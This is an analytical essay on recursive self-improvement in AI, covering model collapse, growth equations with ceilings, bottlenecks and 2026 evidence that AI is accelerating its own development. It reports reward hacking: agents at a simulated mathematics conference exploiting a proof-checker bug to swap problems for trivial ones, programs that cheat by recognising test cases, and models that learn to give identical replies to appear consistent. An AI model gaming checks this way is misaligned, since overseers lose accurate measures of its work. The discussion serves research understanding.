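The share of error that comes from variance can rise while the total error falls, so a rising share is not enough to show complexity collapse. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10. Its error is 0.40, and a quarter of it comes from variance. If a larger model has 0.05 of each, its error is only 0.10, but half of it comes from variance. The larger model is twice as incoherent by this measure, yet it is both less biased and less variable. For collapse, the variance itself would have to grow until the total error increased.

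Variance is also easier to reduce than bias after training. If the larger model's answers were numbers, averaging ten independent attempts would cut its variance to 0.005 and leave its bias unchanged, which would bring its error down to 0.055. Averaging is less useful for an agent that acts in the world, because the agent may not be able to repeat or undo its actions.

None of this evidence shows a collapse that worsens as models grow. Experiments that compared models mostly found that larger or stronger ones worked for longer before failing. Susnjak and colleagues simulated a pattern in which progress gives way to erratic performance past a threshold, but nobody has observed it in real models. Self-conditioning persisted as models grew, but training them to reason removed it in the models that Sinha and colleagues tested. The evidence is weakest for long, open-ended work, where the steps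 are not known in advance and errors are hard to detect. Models could still lose coherence with scale in such work, and puzzles with exact rules would not reveal it.

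## What happens when models are trained on their own output

If developers train each new language model on text that the previous one wrote, the models' output tends to become less varied and less accurate over successive generations. Researchers call this model collapse. It has a different cause from complexity collapse. Each generation passes on only part of the information it received, which can happen to a model of any size, without any increase in size or complexity.

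The effects of training models on their own output matter for recursive self-improvement because human text is limited. *Learning by Surprise* (Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the world has 17 trillion tokens of high-quality human text, growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year. Computation for training grows much faster, so developers have a strong reason to let models write some of their own training data.

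### How variety disappears

In the simplest case, a model counts how often each kind of item occurs in N samples and produces new items with the same frequencies. The next model does the same with N samples of that output, and so on. The diversity D of a model is the probability that two random items it produces are of different kinds.

Drawing two items from the new model amounts to picking twice at random from the N samples that it counted. With probability 1/N, both picks land on the same sample, so the items are identical. Otherwise they land on two separate items from the old model, which differ with probability D. On average, therefore,

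new diversity = D × (1 − 1/N)

and after t generations the original diversity has shrunk by a factor of (1 − 1/N)^t. With 1,000 samples per generation, it halves in about 693 generations. Biologists use essentially the same formula for the loss of genetic variety in small populations.

Rare items usually disappear first. An item that makes up one in 1,000 of the output has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the next 1,000 samples. If it is absent, a model that estimates probabilities only by counting items in those samples can never produce it again.

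Chance alone reduces diversity slowly when samples are plentiful. With a billion independent samples in each generation, diversity would take 693 million generations to halve. Real models can lose diversity much faster because some errors do not shrink as the sample grows. Suppose a model continues a sentence one way 60 per cent of the time and another way the other 40 per cent. Generating text at a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities before rescaling them, so the next model learns a split of 69 to 31. Repeating this for two more generations makes the split 96 to 4, however much text each model produces.

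### Collapse in language models

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the idea of model collapse and published their best-known account of it in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, used its output to train the next model, and repeated the process. Later models increasingly produced improbable errors and repetition. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original data in each round, the models deteriorated only slightly.

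Gambetta and colleagues ran a similar loop with four language models and three collections of text. Each model continued human-written openings of 64 tokens, and the researchers then trained it further on the openings and its continuations. Over repeated cycles, the model concentrated its probability on fewer tokens and did worse on a test of common sense. Shorter human openings made the decline steeper, as did training on the documents the model could predict most easily.

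That last result suggested training on the documents that the model predicted worst. In these experiments, this remedy worked about as well as training on human text alone, and nobody had to label which documents were human. But the pool still contained the original human documents, so the result does not show that this would work without them. The remedy could also select nonsense, which can be hard to predict. Gambetta and colleagues note that repeated training on the same human text can cause similar damage, so machine-written text may not account for all the decline in such experiments.

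### Keeping real data

Even a little real data changes the counting model's future. Suppose each sample comes from the original source with probability α and from the latest model otherwise. Two separate samples now differ with the original probability, D₀, if at least one of them is real. (This holds on average even if only one is real, because chance favours no kind of item over another.) The rule becomes

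new diversity = (1 − 1/N) × [(1 − (1 − α)²) × D₀ + (1 − α)² × D]

Diversity then settles near 2αN/(1 + 2αN) of its original value instead of falling to zero, where αN is the number of real samples in each generation. With one real sample in each generation of 1,000, about two-thirds of the diversity survives indefinitely. Ten real samples preserve 95 per cent and a hundred preserve 99.5 per cent. Diversity survives because real samples keep bringing back kinds of item that chance has removed.

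Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that developers don't have to throw old data away. They found that error kept rising when models were trained only on the latest output, but not when they were trained on all the data so far, including the original human data.

This follows from the counting model, in which the nth batch makes up 1/n of the accumulated data and so reduces diversity by a fraction of only 1/(N × n²). The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so with batches of N = 1,000 the total loss stays below 0.2 per cent however many batches are added. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the same sum limits the error in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. However, the training set grows with every generation, so training takes more computation.

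Other studies are less reassuring. Gambetta and colleagues describe work by Alemohammad and others in which human data delayed collapse but did not prevent it. They also describe work by Briesch and others in which only a steadily expanding dataset preserved diversity, for up to 50 generations. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites a result by Dohmatob and others that even a tiny share of machine-written data can trigger collapse.

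Researchers disagree partly because they define "collapse" differently. For Dohmatob and others, it means that adding data stops improving the model. If 1 per cent of the training text contains a systematic mistake, the model only learns that mistake more precisely from a larger dataset with the same mixture. This limits accuracy, but the model need not get worse from one generation to the next.

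### Zenil's argument and its revision

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, uses model collapse to argue against the singularity, the runaway growth in machine intelligence that Good imagined. In an earlier version of the paper, each training set combines a share α of real data with output from the latest model. Real data can include anything whose correctness does not depend on the model, such as simulation results. Zenil argues that a truly autonomous system would need less and less from outside, so α would tend to zero, making collapse inevitable.

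He predicts two kinds of damage, the loss of variety described above and a drift that occurs because each generation's random errors become the next generation's starting point. If sentences average 20 words with a standard deviation of 10, the average of a 1,000-sentence sample is typically off by about 0.3 words. After 100 generations, these errors typically add up to about 3 words. If a tenth of each generation's training data is real, the typical error levels off at about 0.7 words.

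The earlier argument has two weak points. First, a vanishing share of real data is not enough to cause collapse. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all earlier data and added each new model's output, the human data became an ever smaller share of the total, but the error stayed bounded. Zenil's equation doesn't cover this case because it includes only the latest model's output. Second, larger samples reduce the loss of diversity. If the counting model started with a sample of 1,000 and doubled it every generation, it would lose only about 0.2 per cent of its diversity in total, even with no real data after the start.

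Second, a system can be autonomous without being closed. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a loop that runs without continuous human supervision. This definition allows separate programs to check the model's work. A system that ran its own laboratory would not need human help with each experiment, but it would still learn from the world.

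In the revised text, Zenil accepts much of this. He says it is too strong to claim that entropy is always lost, since a model that copied its predecessor perfectly would stay the same, and he treats selection by evidence as a different process from self-imitation. He also says that a system could be highly autonomous while constantly seeking outside evidence. His remaining claim, that a model does not improve just by producing its own training data, is narrower and more convincing.

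He also changed his case for symbolic methods, which represent knowledge as programs, equations or logical rules. Given the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, a search through short programs might find "list the even numbers" and predict 10 and 12. In the earlier version, he claimed that such a search escapes the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about their source. He dropped that exception in the revised version. Infinitely many other programs also produce sequences that begin with 2, 4, 6 and 8, and preferring the shortest program is an assumption that may be wrong.

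The inequality is a weaker obstacle to self-improvement than it seems, because it does not account for computation. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but finding that move may take an enormous search. A program that plays against itself adds no information to the rules, but it improves by working out their consequences.

In the revised version, Zenil says a language model could do the symbolic work itself if it built explicit models, tested them and kept the ones that passed. This makes the requirement implied by the paper's subtitle, "Without Symbolic Model Synthesis", much easier to meet, because language models already write and run programs.

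To test the argument, he had several methods predict 64 binary digits after seeing the first 16. A small transformer got 54 per cent right, little better than guessing. A method that averaged over all the candidate rules consistent with the 16 digits got 75 per cent, but its list of candidates included the correct rule, while the transformer had only the 16 digits to learn from. Giving shorter programs more weight, in line with the theory, reduced accuracy to 65 per cent. The test is therefore better evidence for searching a well-chosen list of rules than for preferring short programs.

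A second experiment is more relevant to self-improvement. A program started with eight digits and had 14 rounds in which to work out the rule behind them:

| Source of each new digit | Final accuracy, % | Rules identified, % |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 53.8 | 2.1 |
| The true value at a random position | 99.0 | 87.5 |
| The true value where the program was least certain | 100 | 100 |

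All three versions agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so internal consistency did not show which ones were improving. The result is almost unavoidable, because picking one rule out of 11,250 equally likely ones takes about 13.5 bits of information. The program started with eight bits, and its own predictions could not supply the rest. With well-chosen questions, it needed about five rounds on average.

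### What a check adds

In that experiment, the outside source supplied new facts. A proof checker or a set of software tests can also break the closed loop, but it does so by sorting the model's good answers from its bad ones.

Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers are correct, and a checker accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If each new model learns only from the previous model's accepted answers and reproduces them faithfully, the odds of a correct answer grow ninefold with each generation. Accuracy rises from 20 to 69 per cent in the first generation, 95 per cent in the second and 99.5 per cent in the third. If the checker accepted correct and wrong answers equally often, accuracy would stay at 20 per cent.

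The checker does not have to be perfect, but systematic errors are dangerous. Suppose 1 per cent of the original answers are programs that cheat by recognising the test cases and always pass. Correct programs still pass only 90 per cent of the time, because some run too slowly. Applying the same test repeatedly now raises accuracy to a peak of 93 per cent in the third generation, then lowers it. By the 29th generation, more than half the answers are cheats.

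Outside checks have different weaknesses. A sound proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, but the theorem may be misstated. Software tests cover only some of the possible inputs. An experiment can reveal facts that reasoning alone would not, but a poorly designed one can mislead.

A model can also help select training data without writing it. Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, a project that used a language model to rate the educational value of web pages, then trained an automatic filter on those ratings. Training on the selected pages instead of unfiltered text raised scores on two standard tests by 12 and 24 per cent. Most of the information still came from the web.

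### A sudden rise and collapse

An outside check does not guarantee steady improvement, as an experiment from June 2026 shows. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming problems. An automatic grader marked each program right or wrong. The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 25 to 81 per cent in 50 training steps, but had fallen to nearly zero by step 200.

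Those figures come from a single run, but the same pattern appeared in several further runs, with this model and a 3-billion-parameter version, when Lin divided training into ten rounds of 20 steps. The pattern was not complexity collapse, because the number of parameters did not change during training. It also did not come from copying unchecked output, because the grader checked every program.

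Lin attributes the fall to excessive optimisation. In this account, early training strengthens useful skills that the model already has, but further training narrows its behaviour to a few patterns that happened to earn rewards and overwrites its broader ability to write code. This explanation is plausible but remains an interpretation. Two methods of limiting how much the parameters could change did not prevent the collapse. Recovery would be difficult with a right-or-wrong reward, because a model that solves nothing has no successes to learn from.

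Narrower behaviour can reduce the share of problems a model solves in several attempts, even while its score for a single attempt rises. Suppose a model solves each problem 30 per cent of the time, so that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 97 per cent of the time. After training, it always solves half the problems and never solves the others. Its score for a single attempt has risen from 30 to 50 per cent, but its score for ten attempts has fallen from 97 to 50 per cent.

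For the 7-billion-parameter model, Lin compared several remedies by the share of problems solved after all ten rounds:

| Method | Problems solved at the end, % | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original training method | 11.8 | not stated here |
| Early stopping | 22.2 | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7 | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0 | 3 |

Early stopping keeps the best version from each round and ends the next round soon after the step where that peak occurred. Timing matters because the fall usually began around step 17 of 20, too late to correct before the round ended.

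GRPO, a widely used training method, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. If two of eight programs pass, the average reward is 0.25, so a pass counts as 0.75 above average and a failure as 0.25 below. GRPO preserved more of the gains between rounds, but the score still fell by about 17 percentage points from its peak within each round. Combining GRPO with early stopping improved two of three runs, but the third run's score fell to zero in its last round.

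With so few runs, the ranking of the remedies is uncertain. None kept the model near 81 per cent. If the scores are comparable, even the best finished slightly below the 25 per cent at which the long run began. The experiment used fairly small models and a simple training method, so larger projects might not fail in this way. Still, it shows that developers need to watch for a decline and keep earlier versions to return to.

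### Where no outside check exists

Many valuable kinds of work have no quick, reliable test. A company may need years to learn whether a strategy was good, and even then luck may explain the result. No program can establish whether a philosophical argument is deep or a new line of research is promising. People may also be unable to judge work beyond human ability, a difficulty that Google DeepMind's report calls the evaluation problem.

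Judging its own work can help a model when recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku, but the improvement stops when the model can no longer tell better answers from worse ones. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that repeated self-criticism usually stops helping after a few rounds, and that models often make their reasoning worse when they revise it without outside feedback.

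Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can be even worse. Lin describes work in which Kumar and others trained models for a long time to give consistent answers. The models learned to ignore the question and give the same reply every time, which is an easy way to be consistent.

A second model is a better judge if its mistakes differ from those of the model it is judging. The revised version of Zenil's paper compared how 26 language models departed from a set of simple rules for predicting digits. The departures were more alike between models from the same family (correlation 0.47) than between models from different families (0.29). Zenil chose this comparison after seeing another result, so it is only weak evidence for choosing a judge from a different family.

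Zhang and colleagues propose that lasting self-improvement also requires a system to simulate its own workings and test changes to them. They take the idea from von Neumann, who suggested that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones. This is nearly the reverse of complexity collapse, because the decline comes from too little complexity. Zhang and colleagues have no measure of where the threshold lies for language models. They acknowledge that a system that understood itself perfectly could still suffer model collapse, because the fault would lie in its training data.

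## How a ceiling would shape self-improvement, and whether progress shows one

A system that speeds up its own improvement could reach a ceiling much sooner than one that people improve at a steady pace. How much sooner depends on how strongly each gain in capability speeds up the next. Ord starts from the equation that economists commonly use for this feedback:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

Here A is capability, k sets the overall pace, and r is the strength of the feedback.

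### Growth without a ceiling

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 per year, so that capability starts to improve at the same rate whatever the value of r. The curves soon separate:

| r | Kind of growth | A after 1 year | A after 1.9 years | A after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slower than a straight line | 1.41 | 1.70 | 3.3 |
| 0 | Straight line | 1.50 | 1.95 | 6 |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 1.56 | 2.18 | 12 |
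| 1 | Exponential | 1.65 | 2.59 | 148 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 2.00 | 20 | infinite after 2 years |

When r is 1, capability grows by the same percentage every year. If r is below 1, the percentage falls over time. If r is above 1, it rises until the curve becomes vertical at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Researchers expect the equation to stop fitting reality before that date.

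None of these curves has a ceiling. Even in the slowest case, with r at −1, A reaches 100 after 9,999 years and eventually passes every higher level. Ord points out that this results from the equation's simple form, and that more flexible equations can level off. Still, Thorstad's observation that good ideas become harder to find supports a low r, which slows growth without imposing a ceiling.

Economists often derive r from a formula that Charles Jones published in 1995:

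rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, making them more efficient is like hiring more researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The exponent on A is then r = 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2 and percentage growth keeps rising. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.8 and percentage growth falls each year, even though AI does all the research. Ord calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion because A measures the efficiency of AI researchers in this derivation.

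*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as the case in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training computation. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee this if r were 0.8, though some writers have assumed that full automation always would. Two of the paper's nine authors, in a note for METR (2026), blame much of the confusion in this debate on conflicting definitions of recursive self-improvement.

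Jafari and colleagues propose measuring r from companies' own records by plotting the logarithm of the improvement rate against the logarithm of capability. The slope of the line is r. For example, if the rate of improvement rises 2.3-fold when capability doubles, r is 1.2. Ord rightly cautions that whether growth explodes depends on the whole future curve, not on the part measured so far. He treats a slope above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and a slope below 1 as limited evidence against it.

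### Adding a ceiling

The simplest equation with a ceiling multiplies exponential growth by a factor that shrinks to zero as capability approaches a maximum, K:

rate of improvement = kA × (1 − A/K)

At 1 per cent of K, growth is only 1 per cent slower than it would be with no ceiling. It is 10 per cent slower at 10 per cent of K, and 50 per cent slower at half of K.

Suppose capability grows tenfold a year when it is far below the ceiling, K. It then takes two years to go from 1 per cent of K to half, about another year to reach 90 per cent, and one more year to reach 99 per cent. Capability has no agreed unit, so measuring its growth rate to within 30 per cent would be difficult. Even with that precision, the slowdown would exceed the measurement error only when capability reached about 30 per cent of K, some four months before the halfway point.

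Early data can't distinguish a ceiling 100 times above present capability from one a million times above it, or from no ceiling at all, so a long record of smooth exponential growth is poor evidence against a ceiling. Being sure that a ceiling exists is also no reason to expect growth to be slowing already.

There could be even less warning of a ceiling. If the factor were 1 − (A/K)^4, growth at half of K would be only 6 per cent slower than without a ceiling. Nobody knows which formula would apply to AI.

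### The time around the loop

A self-improvement loop moves in steps, although the equations so far treat improvement as continuous. A person or an AI system has to design, train and deploy each new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the duration of each step the "generation time" and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

If every turn takes a year, capability can't become infinite by any date, because only finitely many turns fit in before it. Suppose each turn adds the square of current capability. Starting from 1, capability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then over three million. Every value is finite, whereas the continuous equation with r at 2 reaches infinity in a finite time. For a singularity, the turns must shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. The gain per turn can then stay constant or even shrink,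 provided the gains still add up without limit.

Ord illustrates this with a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling could take less than a month, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips, computers would be about 260,000 times faster after five years and would keep doubling in speed every month.

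Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, while designing a better training method takes months. An agent can redesign its scaffold (the software that feeds it information and carries out its actions) in seconds, but the gains probably run out soon if the model stays the same.

Putting the minimum together with a ceiling, Ord expects four phases:

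- People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- AI shortens the loop, so the growth rate rises.
- The loop reaches its minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
- Capability nears the ceiling and levels off.

Suppose each turn of self-improvement doubles capability. The first takes a year, each later turn is 10 per cent shorter, and none can take less than a month. Suppose also that the ceiling is 13 orders of magnitude above the start, or about 43 doublings. The turns would keep getting shorter for about nine years, covering 24 doublings. The other 19, at a month each, would take little more than a year and a half, ignoring the slowdown near the top. A ceiling a thousand times higher would add only ten months. If the minimum turn were six months, the whole climb would take about 23 years. In this example, the minimum length of a turn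 affects the timing far more than the position of the ceiling does.

The end of the second phase could easily be mistaken for a ceiling, because growth stops accelerating and forecasts that assumed further acceleration start to fail. Yet capability is rising faster than ever at that point.

### Complexity as a brake

Ord also gives a more general equation, in which a damping term works against improvement:

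rate of improvement = f(A) − g(A)

Here f(A) represents what drives improvement and g(A) represents what slows it. The slowing might come from running out of things to improve or from the strain of growing complexity. The g(A) term is the clearest place to include complexity collapse in the mathematics of self-improvement, but the equation describes capability levelling off where the two terms are equal. Capability would fall only if g(A) exceeded f(A).

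Something that slows self-improvement sets a ceiling only if the losses it causes eventually equal the gains. Suppose self-improvement adds 0.5A per year to a system's capability, A. If complexity subtracts 0.1A per year, perhaps through extra checking and coordination, capability still grows exponentially, at 0.4A per year. If complexity instead subtracts 0.001A² per year, the losses equal the gains when A reaches 500, and growth stops there. Redesigning the system so that complexity subtracts half as much at any given A would raise that ceiling to 1,000. Anyone who argues that complexity sets a ceiling therefore has to show that the losses grow faster than the gains, even after such redesigns.

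Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI models will become central to their own development, but that a "complexity brake" and other friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. It argues that adding more agents and computation to a problem also adds more loss and repetition. This resembles a λ below 1 in Jones's formula. If the prediction is right, self-improvement will fall short of the explosion some people expect, but linear progress would not imply a ceiling.

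### How long the room would last

Davidson and colleagues estimate that effective compute could grow by about 13 orders of magnitude through better software, and by 24 in total with energy captured on Earth. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would reach those limits in about 13 and 24 years, respectively.

The first of these times is too short, because only part of the tenfold growth comes from software. Better algorithms contribute a factor of about three a year, and at that rate 13 orders of magnitude would take 27 years to use up. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if investment stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. If effective compute grew only fourfold a year, 24 orders of magnitude would take 40 years to use up.

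All of these times would be shorter if growth accelerated. If the growth rate started at one order of magnitude a year and rose by a fifth every year, 13 orders of magnitude would be used up in about seven years and 24 in less than ten. If effective compute instead grew tenfold every year, it would be at a tenth of its maximum one year before reaching it. Capability may stop improving with extra computation much earlier, so these times are not forecasts for capability.

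AI's total output would keep growing even if each model's capability plateaued. Genewein and colleagues consider a future where individual systems stall near human level while effective compute keeps growing. Developers could then run more copies, and the paper cites an estimate that the AI population would grow about 25-fold a year. If the price of computation fell fourfold every year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. It is an open question whether millions of human-level systems would together solve problems that none could solve alone, and the answer probably differs between tasks.

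### Bottlenecks outside physics

*From AGI to ASI*, which Genewein and colleagues published in June 2026 and have since revised, lists seven bottlenecks and what might counter each of them:

| Bottleneck | Possible countermeasures |
|---|---|
| Too little good training data | Simulations, data that AI generates itself, methods that need less data |
| Costs and resource needs that grow too fast | Income from AI, greater efficiency, more construction |
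| Neural networks that prove insufficient | New designs and training methods |
| Research that gets harder | AI that forms better hypotheses and needs fewer experiments |
| Inability to form new concepts | Learning from raw data and experiments, large groups of AI systems |
| No good way to score superhuman work | Tests that AI creates, human judgement with AI assistance |
| Deliberate slowdown | Economic, political and military competition |

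Most of these bottlenecks are not limits of physics. Physics affects the supply of energy and materials and sets the speed of many experiments, but it does not determine how much useful text people have written or what governments will allow. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether each bottleneck would halt progress for years or only slow it.

The evaluation problem, the lack of good tests for superhuman work, bears most directly on self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. A developer who watched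 only the number of accepted proofs would have seen steady progress.

Genewein and colleagues suggest basing tests on open-ended goals such as scientific progress, which are harder to fake. But results come rarely, so waiting for them lengthens each round of self-improvement and sets a minimum time between generations of models.

Harder research takes longer, however many artificial researchers work on it, because they have to wait for their experiments. In AI, these experiments involve larger and larger training runs. Manufacturing a better chip also takes time that faster thinking can't eliminate.

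The argument for a bottleneck in concepts is more speculative. Genewein and colleagues think that a language model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it written before Newton, would be very unlikely to reach general relativity, because it would lack calculus and a concept of universal gravitation. If today's models are similarly confined to human concepts, a machine would have to find new ones in raw observations and check them against the world. That would limit the speed of progress to the pace of laboratory science. The example is suggestive, but nobody has trained such a model, and even physicists needed more than two centuries and many new experiments to get from Newton to Einstein.

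### The trend in capability

In November 2024 many people thought progress had started to level off. Hürriyet Daily News, in *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?*, reported a growing belief in Silicon Valley that larger models were bringing smaller gains. Gary Marcus said he had always called it a fantasy to hope that scaling would lead to general intelligence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied on social media that "there is no wall".

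The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, shows no levelling off since December 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score was 142.3 that month, with OpenAI's o1. It rose to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The last gain is equivalent to about 16 points a year. Developers found new ways to improve models, including training them to reason at length, though the sceptics of 2024 may have been right that adding text and parameters was bringing smaller improvements.

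Claims about a change of pace depend partly on which models an analyst counts, so Epoch AI prepares the data in four ways when it tests for acceleration. One version includes only models that set a record when they appeared, and another includes every main numbered release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The time horizon has risen quickly too. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, puts the newer trend at about tenfold a year. But METR's longest tasks take a person about 16 hours, and METR considers estimates beyond that length unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. For models at or above that level, the measure can't show whether growth is continuing or has levelled off.

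Progress can also appear to plateau because of the success rate chosen. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, an article in The Decoder, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a record horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for tasks it completes half the time. For tasks it completes 80 per cent of the time, the horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Neither figure was precise, because the test had few long tasks.

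### When a test runs out

A benchmark score can't exceed 100 per cent, so scores can level off even while a model's capability keeps rising. Ho, Denain and colleagues used an S-shaped formula to relate scores to capability. With its slope set to 1, a model that starts at 50 per cent would score 73, 88, 95 and 98 per cent as its capability rose one unit at a time. The first unit adds 23 points and the fourth adds only 3.

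The true maximum is often below 100 per cent, because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. In its analysis of one benchmark, Epoch AI corrects for this and for lucky guesses:

corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (maximum − guessing rate)

If guessing gives a score of 25 per cent and faults in the test limit scores to 95 per cent, correcting for both turns a raw score of 60 per cent into 50 per cent. A model stuck at a raw score of 95 per cent has a corrected score of 100 per cent.

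When models master a benchmark, researchers call it saturated and write a harder one. Second Thoughts explains in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* that this makes long-term trends hard to chart, because scores on the old and new tests are not comparable. Saturation can also make models look better than they are. By 2018 language models had beaten people on a test of reading comprehension, yet they were of little use for most work.

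The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent when the tier appeared in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version in September 2026. After that, the test could measure almost no further progress in mathematics, but progress continued. In late November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof took 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

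Mathematics is also work that a program can check. A series of proofs is strong evidence against a general plateau at the level of existing tests, but weak evidence about skills that no program can score.

### How much AI speeds up its own development

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that it was handing a growing share of AI development to its own models, but that fully autonomous self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. In September it found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Its estimates of the speed-up then rose to at least 1.5-fold in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7-fold in that for Haiku 5.5.

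METR examined Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October and published its own report on 5 November. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included unreleased Anthropic models.

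METR was confident that growth in training computation had not sped up, and it attributed roughly 80 per cent of the present acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty. This is evidence of a working feedback loop, but it does not establish self-sustaining acceleration, which would have to continue even if computation and staff stopped growing. It fits the second phase of Ord's scheme, when AI shortens the loop.

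Anthropic's staff gave much larger estimates of their own speed-up. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reports that users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. This figure is compatible with the smaller one, however. If 55 per cent of the work of building a model went 12 times faster and the rest did not speed up, the whole job would go only twice as fast. The rest might include waiting for training runs, so a minimum generation time could already be limiting the overall speed-up.

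METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computation and data that would hold back progress over the next 12 months. It found no significant ones, but it had changed its mind several times during the investigation and was not confident. Outsiders can't check this finding because, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

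METR cautions that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would exaggerate the acceleration. It also notes that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that models may have improved less at other work.

A controlled experiment would settle more. Researchers would have to do comparable work with and without AI, as The Decoder explains in an article about another METR measure. METR says such an experiment would be very informative but hard to organise.

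### Work that is harder to check

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the usual charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real jobs. He compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks and that the ones models can handle are much shorter. The length of OpenAI's internal tasks that models could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied, so the gap between the forecasts and the data widened.

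Mowshowitz draws nearly the opposite conclusion from METR's report. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and he sees no clear bottleneck.

Both can be right about their own data. METR measured well-defined tasks at Anthropic, while Naam looked at everyday research at other companies and used little, if any, data from Anthropic because Anthropic had not published comparable figures. If AI improves quickly on tasks where a program can check the answer and slowly on others, the index will accelerate while the horizon for real work lags behind. The evaluation problem would produce this pattern, but so would an ordinary delay while people learn how to give new models difficult work.

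Naam's evidence counts against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but it doesn't support a nearby ceiling. Growth was slow over the four months but didn't stop, and four months is too short to distinguish a lasting slowdown from a temporary one. A stronger case for a ceiling would require the horizon for real work to stay flat through several new generations of models.

### Pauses for safety

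A chart of released models can flatten because a company decides not to release one. In the autumn of 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #188*, OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra before its release because of alignment failures, meaning it did not reliably behave as its developers intended. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

If a developer's best model improves steadily by 15 points a year on the capabilities index, but the developer releases nothing for six months, the public record stays level and then jumps by 7.5 points. METR's work at Anthropic gives a real example of the difference between public and internal progress. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at the company's public models could argue that its rate of progress had not changed apart from one jump, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

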